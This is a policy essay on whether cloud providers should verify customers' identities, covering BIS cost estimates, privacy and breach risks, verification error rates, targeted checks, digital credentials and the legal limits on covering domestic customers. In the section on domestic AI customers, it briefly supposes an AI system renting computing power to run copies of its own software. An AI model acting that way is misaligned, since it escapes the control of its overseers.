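No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the directions reduced abuse. CERT-In recorded about 1.39 million security incidents in 2022 and 2.04 million in 2024, but the directions also required companies to report incidents within six hours, so the increase may simply reflect more reporting.

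China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, forbids companies from providing internet access, domain names or messaging to users who don't give their real identity. Alibaba Cloud makes customers verify their identity before they rent a server in mainland China.

The best evidence from China that identity checks affect abuse concerns domain names. In December 2009, the registry for names ending in .cn began demanding identity papers and a business license. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko, Félegyházi and colleagues compared registrations with the links in spam and found that spammers largely abandoned new .cn names, but many moved to Russia's .ru. A national rule on servers might likewise push criminals to other countries. That would satisfy a government that mainly wants them off its own networks, but it would do less for victims, who can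 be attacked from anywhere.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' real names before letting them post comments. By the government's own figures, abusive comments fell only from 13.9 to 13.0 percent of the total. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from two popular sites run by one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement a year later, partly because users had moved to foreign sites. Online comments are a different problem from rented servers, but this record suggests that a universal identity check may do little by itself to change behavior.

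### The Commerce Department's cost estimates

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 American companies and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The lower count covers a core group of providers. The higher count adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the bureau expected that most of them didn't resell IaaS.

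The checks account for $71.5 million of the upper estimate, which assumes that each of the 1,837 companies opens 1,000 relevant accounts a year and that each check costs about $39. Keeping the written programs up to date would cost slightly more, at $72.8 million. In the lower estimate, the checks cost $77,880, enough for about 2,000 checks a year across the whole industry. That is hard to believe, because the market has four very large providers, and each probably opens far more foreign accounts than that on its own.

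The upper estimate could be too high, because it includes many companies the proposal wouldn't affect, or too low, because 1,000 new accounts is a small number for a host that sells cheap servers to individuals. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that BIS gave no support for its figure, and pointed out that there are nearly 200 million live websites.

A $39 identity check would use up more than half of the $72 that the nurse in Manila pays in her first year. Automated checks are much cheaper. Stripe, a payments company, has advertised a check of a document and a selfie for $1.50. Most of the remaining cost would come from employees helping people who fail the automated check.

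A small host also has to build the system. One of the Coalition's members estimated that this would take a small company at least a year of engineering work and cost more than $1 million. A host with 5,000 customers like the nurse takes in $360,000 a year, so at that price it would probably close or stop serving foreigners. The estimate comes from a company that opposed the rule, and a host might pay much less by sending customers to a verification company's website. But even a tenth of the estimated amount would be a large expense.

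The Chamber of Commerce asked for lighter requirements for smaller and less risky providers. BIS had already rejected a full exemption for small companies, because attackers could use an exempt company to reach everyone else's networks. That reasoning seems right for tracing hackers, who would soon learn which hosts were exempt. But BIS admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the proposal's benefits, so it is unknown whether checking small accounts would be worth even the lower cost estimate.

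### What the customer risks

Most individuals already give up some anonymity when they pay by card, because the card carries their name and the bank knows who they are. A passport check takes more anonymity from someone who has avoided traceable payments, such as a journalist who runs a server to receive documents from sources.

Governments have used account records against journalists. In 2005, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for sending an official document abroad, using information that Yahoo had supplied about his email account. An American provider has more freedom to refuse a foreign government's request for such records. But under the 2024 proposal, foreign resellers would hold the identity records of their own customers, so a dissident who bought through a local reseller would be identifying herself to a company that her government could order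 to hand over her records.

CDT called the two-year retention period disproportionate because it would apply to all foreign customers, however harmless. It also warned that the stored records would attract the kind of hackers the proposal was meant to stop, and that customers might move to foreign services with weaker security.

CDT gave no figures on data breaches, but some have been large. In September 2022, the Australian telephone company Optus lost data on about 9.8 million current and former customers, including identity document numbers for some 2.1 million of them. In October 2025, the messaging company Discord said that about 70,000 users might have had photographs of their identity documents exposed through a contractor. Discord had collected the photographs to handle appeals about users' ages. A cloud provider that checked documents only for disputed accounts could build up a similar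 collection, unless it deleted each image after settling the case.

The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to rent servers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many customers an identity check would exclude. In the United States, researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that 2.6 million adult citizens had no government-issued photo ID. A universal rule would affect them, though the 2024 proposal mostly wouldn't.

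People with valid documents can also fail identity checks. In *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers, Cruz-Ortiz and colleagues tested five products that compare a selfie with an identity document, using 3,991 volunteers. One product that treated demographic groups alike still rejected about 10.5 percent of genuine users, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

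At that 10.5 percent rate, a provider with 10,000 honest applicants would wrongly reject about 1,050 of them on the first attempt. Many might pass on a second try or with an employee's help. The volunteers were in the United States. A provider that operates worldwide has to recognize many more kinds of document, so its error rate could well be higher.

Checks can also pass people they shouldn't. In February 2024, a reporter at the news site 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a computer-generated image of a fake ID. The federal advisory committee that the Coalition cites warned that identity checks could do "more harm than good", because the trade in stolen identities would grow to meet attackers' demand. Someone might then rent a server in the nurse's name, and she might learn of it from the police.

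The Coalition predicted that customers would leave but gave no sign-up figures. Pornhub reported that its traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80 percent after it began checking visitors' ages there in 2023, using the state's digital driver's license. People are far more embarrassed about visiting a pornography site than about renting a server, and they could easily go to sites that didn't check. A cloud provider would surely lose a smaller share, but its customers could also easily buy cheap hosting elsewhere.

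### Checking only some small accounts

A provider can avoid many of these drawbacks by asking for identification only when something about the account calls for it. The payment method is an obvious trigger. In 2023, the security company Halcyon accused the hosting company Cloudzy of renting servers to ransomware gangs and government hackers, and reported that Cloudzy accepted cryptocurrency and asked for little more than an email address. Halcyon estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the activity on Cloudzy's servers could be malicious. Cloudzy's chief executive told Reuters that only about 2 percent of its customers were malicious. In November 2026, Cloudzy adopted an identity check for customers who pay with cryptocurrency.

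Requiring identification from customers who pay in cryptocurrency makes sense because these payments often come without a bank's identity check. But a hacker with a stolen card would avoid the requirement, while a dissident in Iran who can't get a Visa card from a local bank would have to show her passport. A host could instead let her pay in cryptocurrency for one small server and ask for identification only if she wanted more.

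A provider could also check the identity of anyone who rents an advanced GPU. Amazon and Google generally make new customers request permission to use their most powerful GPUs, so they could ask for identification then. This would make it harder to split a large AI job among many accounts. It would also catch some hackers who want GPUs for cracking passwords, though not the many who need only an ordinary server. But a student who rents one H100 for an afternoon would have to show a passport for $8 worth of computing, which is excessive. Checking only customers who rent at least a few dozen chips would exempt her and still make splitting a large job inconvenient.

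Abuse reports are a better trigger for tracing hackers. A provider that receives credible evidence of an attack could suspend the server, save its logs and require identification before the customer rents anything else. These steps come too late for the first victim, but they make it harder for the attacker to keep coming back. The Institute for Security and Technology also saw more promise in programs against abuse than in identifying customers, provided that BIS gave companies time to build the programs and a fair process before revoking an exemption.

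This check could be abused through false complaints. A government that wanted to know who ran an opposition newspaper could report the newspaper's server for sending malware and wait for the provider to demand a passport. The provider should therefore examine the evidence itself before asking for identification, and should never give the customer's name to the person who complained.

A host can also limit what a new account can do. Many hosts block outgoing email from new servers because spammers abuse it, and they could also cap the number of servers and the amount of traffic. The nurse's game would run normally under such limits. The 2024 proposal would let a provider keep an account open with restrictions or extra monitoring even after verification has failed. It would be reasonable to extend this option to customers who rent a $6 server and prefer not to identify themselves. Investigators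 would lose some names, but for small accounts that seems better than collecting millions of passports, given how little evidence there is that universal checks reduce attacks.

### Digital credentials

When a provider has to check someone's identity, a digital credential can be safer than a photograph of a document. The most common kind in the United States is a driver's license that a state issues to a person's phone. The state signs the license digitally, and the provider's software can verify the signature, so a forger can't simply edit the picture. The holder must use a fingerprint, face scan or PIN before the phone shares anything.

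On 8 September 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and four other federal financial regulators confirmed that banks may accept digital credentials when they verify customers. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, an unexpired credential from a government can count as a document, while one from a private company can't and needs more scrutiny. Banks don't have to accept either kind, and the guidance doesn't apply to cloud providers. But BIS asked in 2024 whether providers should accept digital identification, and it could now cite the banks' rules in a final rule.

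The guidance leaves open how to treat credentials from foreign governments. That is a minor gap for most American banks but a large one for the 2024 proposal, which would verify only foreign customers. EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, so a provider may soon be able to use one to check a customer in Lisbon. The nurse in Manila would need her government to issue a credential that American software recognizes.

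A credential that proves only one fact, such as where a customer lives, protects her privacy but doesn't help trace an attack, because nobody can recover her name from it. One solution is for a separate organization to check the customer's identity and give the cloud provider only a code, which the organization would link to her name if a court ordered it to. The provider would then have no passport records to lose, but the organization would hold a large store of identities and need very good security.

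A dissident has a further problem if the government she opposes issues her credential. Some systems contact the issuer each time someone uses a credential, which would tell that government where she was opening an account. A provider should accept only credentials that it can check without contacting the issuer. It should also offer another way to prove identity, such as showing a passport on an unrecorded video call, for people who can't safely use a credential.

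## Domestic customers and the case for covering them

Under the 2024 proposed rule, the nurse in Manila would have to prove who she is to rent her $6 server, while a man in Ohio renting the same server generally would not. People who want to cover him too argue that U.S. residents cause some of the harm themselves, that foreign actors work through Americans, and that a rule based on nationality lets anyone who can pass as domestic avoid the check. There is evidence for all three claims, but in many of the known cases the culprit would have passed an identity check or never faced one.

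### Residents who do harm themselves

Matthew Gatrel of Illinois ran one website that sold attacks to knock other people's sites offline and another that rented out servers, some already set up to launch such attacks. Prosecutors counted more than 200,000 attacks, and a federal jury convicted him in 2021. A rule covering only foreign customers would have produced no record of him.

A domestic rule can also miss residents. In 2025, Matthew Lane, a college student in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to stealing data from PowerSchool, which makes software for schools. The ransom demand threatened to release the details of more than 60 million students. According to prosecutors, Lane moved the data to a server he leased in Ukraine, where an American identity rule would have had no effect.

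The evidence about AI is thinner. No public case seems to involve a resident who rented a large cluster to build a dangerous model. In January 2025, a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but a check on people who rent servers wouldn't have affected him because he used a chat service.

The argument for checking domestic AI customers therefore rests mostly on future risk. Egan and Heim expected that coming models might carry out automated cyberattacks or help non-experts design biological weapons, and those dangers don't depend on the developer's nationality. They also raised the possibility that an AI system might try to rent computing power, for example to run copies of its own software. Such a system has no nationality, so a rule for foreigners would be poorly suited to it. Checking that a real person or company stands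 behind every account would make renting harder for the system, though it might still use someone else's login.

### Foreign actors with American helpers

In October 2025, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a chip-smuggling case. The Justice Department said they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, and had received more than $50 million that originated in China. A cloud provider that verified Hao Global's identity would have found a genuine Texas company, so the source of the money would have been a much better clue.

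Christina Chapman of Arizona helped North Koreans get remote jobs at 309 American companies. The companies sent work laptops to her house, believing their new employees lived there, and the North Koreans logged in to the laptops from abroad. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Both cases show that foreign actors can find Americans to help them, though neither involved renting servers. Cloudzy, the hosting company that Halcyon accused of serving ransomware gangs, is a closer example because it rented machines from other hosting companies. Those companies would have seen an American customer, since Cloudzy was registered in the United States, but Halcyon concluded that it was almost certainly run from Tehran.

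Verifying domestic customers would give providers a record of each of these helpers, so an investigator would have someone to question. It wouldn't identify the foreigners they were helping unless the provider also asked who would use the machines and who was paying.

Chapman's case also bears on the claim that verifying only foreign customers rewards posing as American. If providers verified everyone, an impostor could no longer just lie on a form and would need an identity good enough to pass a check. That would be harder, but the North Koreans got the jobs even though American employers have to examine new employees' identity documents.

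### Why American rules stop at foreigners

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the 2024 proposal, covers only transactions with a foreign interest, and the threat it is used against must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". When one Texan rents a server in Dallas from another, there is normally no foreign interest. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that the president can't use it to impose tariffs. Although that case addressed a different question, the ruling makes it look riskier to read the act broadly enough to cover domestic cloud customers.

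Export-control law has a different limit, because it mainly regulates goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. BIS's earlier view was that cloud services aren't exports, and Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still described that view as current in January. The remote access rule departs from it only for data centers abroad, so it gives BIS no power over an American who rents American machines.

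The Biden administration used another law, the Defense Production Act, to seek information about domestic AI. The act lets the government survey the industries that national defense depends on. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring American companies to report plans to train models above 10²⁶ operations or to operate very large computing clusters. Ordering a company to check every customer's identity would go much further than asking about its own cluster. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order also removed the instruction behind the BIS proposal.

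A general domestic duty would therefore almost certainly need an act of Congress. Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce, since customers and machines are often in different states. The act would have to say which rentals it covered, what providers had to collect, how long they kept it and how officials could get it.

California nearly adopted such a duty. Its legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made operators of very large clusters identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a leading model. Operators would also have had to ask about the customer's business purpose and be able to shut the work down. The bill applied to Americans and foreigners alike. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it focused on the largest models. The narrower law he signed a year later, SB 53, places duties on AI developers but doesn't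 require cluster operators to identify customers.

### A restricted company renting in Virginia

Suppose a Shanghai company rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia. Together the chips provide about 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold in the remote access rule. The data center doesn't need a license for this rental, though it would if the machines were in Finland.

According to the National Law Review, chips installed in an American data center have not been exported, and the export rules define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. The rule's preamble refers to data centers outside the United States, and the part quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concerns "overseas data centers". The omission of American data centers fits the rule's purpose as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it, which was to stop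 companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries.

Chinese companies have reportedly used this route. In June 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States.

Some rules apply to such rentals. An American provider can't serve a customer whose property is blocked under sanctions, and it can't knowingly support certain weapons or military-intelligence work. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), published two days before BIS announced the remote access rule, advises American operators to check tenants and cloud customers and to watch for remote access by restricted parties. It also suggests that owners, operators, cloud providers and tenants agree in advance on who will do the checking. But this is a law firm's advice, and providers can ignore it. The 2024 proposal would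 have required providers to identify the Shanghai company, but no final version is known to exist.

There is a reasonable case for letting the company rent in Virginia. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese customers because a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after export. They also feared that a ban would reduce American providers' market share and push Chinese companies to build their own capacity. By that reasoning, an American data center is the safest place for the rental. But the government can hardly use the power to cut off a customer if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. The lack of a rule requiring providers to identify restricted companies is therefore harder to defend than the lack of a license requirement.

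The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS close the gap. Latham & Watkins (2026) describe the House bill as giving BIS authority over remote access to controlled items in the United States. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* quotes the bill's definition of remote access as access "by a foreign person through a network connection" from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

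Export rules normally treat someone on a student visa as a foreign person. The bill could therefore cover the Chinese citizen in California if she used a server in Virginia, although she counts as a domestic customer under the 2024 proposal. The Senate version is narrower and, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025), concerns access by foreign persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Neither bill appears to cover American customers.

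The Shanghai company could rent the machines in Virginia in several ways, none of which the remote access rule covers. The table shows what three other measures would add.

| How the Shanghai company rents | 2024 proposal, if adopted | House bill, if BIS used it | Verification of every large customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own name | Provider verifies it | BIS could require a license | Provider verifies it |
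| Through its own Delaware subsidiary | Provider verifies only foreign individuals who own 25 percent or have substantial control | BIS could probably act if staff in Shanghai log in | Provider finds the parent if it asks about ownership |
| Through a Texas company that trains a model for it | Provider doesn't have to verify the Texas company | Probably no effect if only Americans log in | Provider verifies the Texas company, but learns of the client only if told |

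The best argument for covering domestic customers in AI computing is that a foreign company's Delaware subsidiary can be entirely open about its ownership and still fall outside a rule for foreign customers. But if Congress wanted only to find restricted companies, it could make providers ask large corporate customers about their parent companies without requiring identification from every American customer.

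### Anonymity and searches

American courts have long protected anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in the case of a woman who had opposed a school tax. In *Watchtower Bible v. Village of Stratton* (2002), it struck down a permit requirement for people promoting a cause door to door, partly because applicants had to give up their anonymity. Someone who rents a small server to publish a political newsletter could make a similar argument against having to show identification.

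The government could cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages. A law can therefore require some people to prove a fact about themselves before they reach lawful material. But the Court relied heavily on the state's interest in protecting children. A cloud law would need a different justification, and it would affect people who publish as well as people who read.

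Requiring identity checks only for large customers would avoid most of this problem. A company that spends more than $1 million a month on GPUs is in a very different position from someone handing out leaflets. It might still claim that training a model is a form of expression, but an identity check would hardly prevent the training.

The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, would probably allow Congress to require cloud providers to record customers' names and payment details. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that customers have no protected expectation of privacy in those records.

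*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) makes the answer less certain for logs. The Court held that police generally need a warrant to get detailed records of a person's location from a phone company, even though the company holds them. A two-year log of every place from which a customer managed her server might also reveal her movements, though less precisely.

Hotel registers may be the closest comparison. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the records to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. No one disputed the duty to keep the records. A cloud law could require providers to keep records too, but it should let them challenge a demand before handing anything over.

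### How far the bank comparison holds

Since 2003, American banks have had to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from nearly every individual who opens an account. Nationality mainly affects which number the customer gives, since Americans provide a taxpayer number and foreigners can use a passport number. Banks avoid much of the difficulty in the 2024 proposal because they don't have to sort customers by nationality before verifying them. The requirement exempts government agencies, most companies listed on American stock exchanges, and existing customers whose identity the bank reasonably believes it knows.

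But banks have their own reasons to know their customers. They lend money, report interest to the tax authorities and need to return deposits to the right person. A hosting company that takes $6 in advance has much less need to know who paid. Banks can also look for money laundering in the payments they handle, while a cloud provider usually can't see what a customer's server does. Servers are also more closely tied to publishing than bank accounts are. For small accounts, a better comparison may be a prepaid mobile phone, which Americans have long been able to buy without showing identification.

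The comparison works better for large AI customers, whose dealings with a provider already resemble those of a corporate borrower with a bank.

The bank rules are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and covers much more than identity checks.

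A law alone may not change behavior either. Egan and Heim report that regulators left the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act largely unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. A requirement to verify domestic cloud customers would therefore need an agency with enough staff to enforce it. For comparison, FinCEN, which enforces the bank rules, received $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, including money for 350 staff.

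### Reaching domestic customers without verifying them

Opponents of domestic coverage can point out that American investigators already have good tools for finding Americans. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can subpoena a provider for a customer's name, address, payment details and connection times. If the name is false, the payment card may lead to an American bank that has verified its holder, and the IP address may lead to an American internet company that knows where the connection is. If the customer is foreign, tracing either one may require another government's help.

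The arrest of Paige Thompson shows how quickly investigators can catch a domestic hacker. Thompson, a former Amazon engineer in Seattle, searched for badly configured accounts on Amazon's cloud and copied Capital One's data on more than 100 million people. She used tools to hide her internet connection, but she also posted about the theft on a page that carried her name, and the FBI arrested her 12 days after someone alerted the bank. Investigators can't count on hackers being so careless. A resident who uses a stolen card and hides his IP address could be as hard to find as a foreigner.

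Keeping identity records on people whom nobody suspects of anything also carries a long-term risk. In 2017, the Justice Department served a warrant on DreamHost, a Los Angeles hosting company, for records about a website that had organized protests against President Trump's inauguration. DreamHost said the demand would expose some 1.3 million visitor IP addresses. The department narrowed its request after the company objected, and a judge added protections for people who had only visited the site. If providers had to verify everyone, a similar demand for customer records could identify the people who rent servers for protest groups.

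Cost is a strong objection to checking every domestic customer but a weak one to checking only the largest. If the $71.5 million a year in the Bureau of Industry and Security's upper estimate covers checking 30 percent of all new accounts, checking the rest at the same price per account would add about $167 million a year. If 1,000 new domestic customers a year each rented more than 758 H100s, checking them would cost $500,000 a year even at $500 each.

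For AI, governments can also regulate the developer directly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 imposes similar duties. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A cloud provider that rents tens of thousands of chips to one of these companies already knows who the customer is, so checking the directors' passports would add almost nothing.

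The developer laws are less useful for finding a company that nobody has heard of. Training DeepSeek V3 took about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations that the laws use as a threshold, so a new American company could build a comparable model without coming under the main duties of either law. A developer above the threshold could also fail to report, and the state might not notice. Egan and Heim suggested using the cloud provider as a checkpoint in such cases. The provider can see the size of the rental even if the developer tells the government nothing, which is a good reason to identify large domestic customers.
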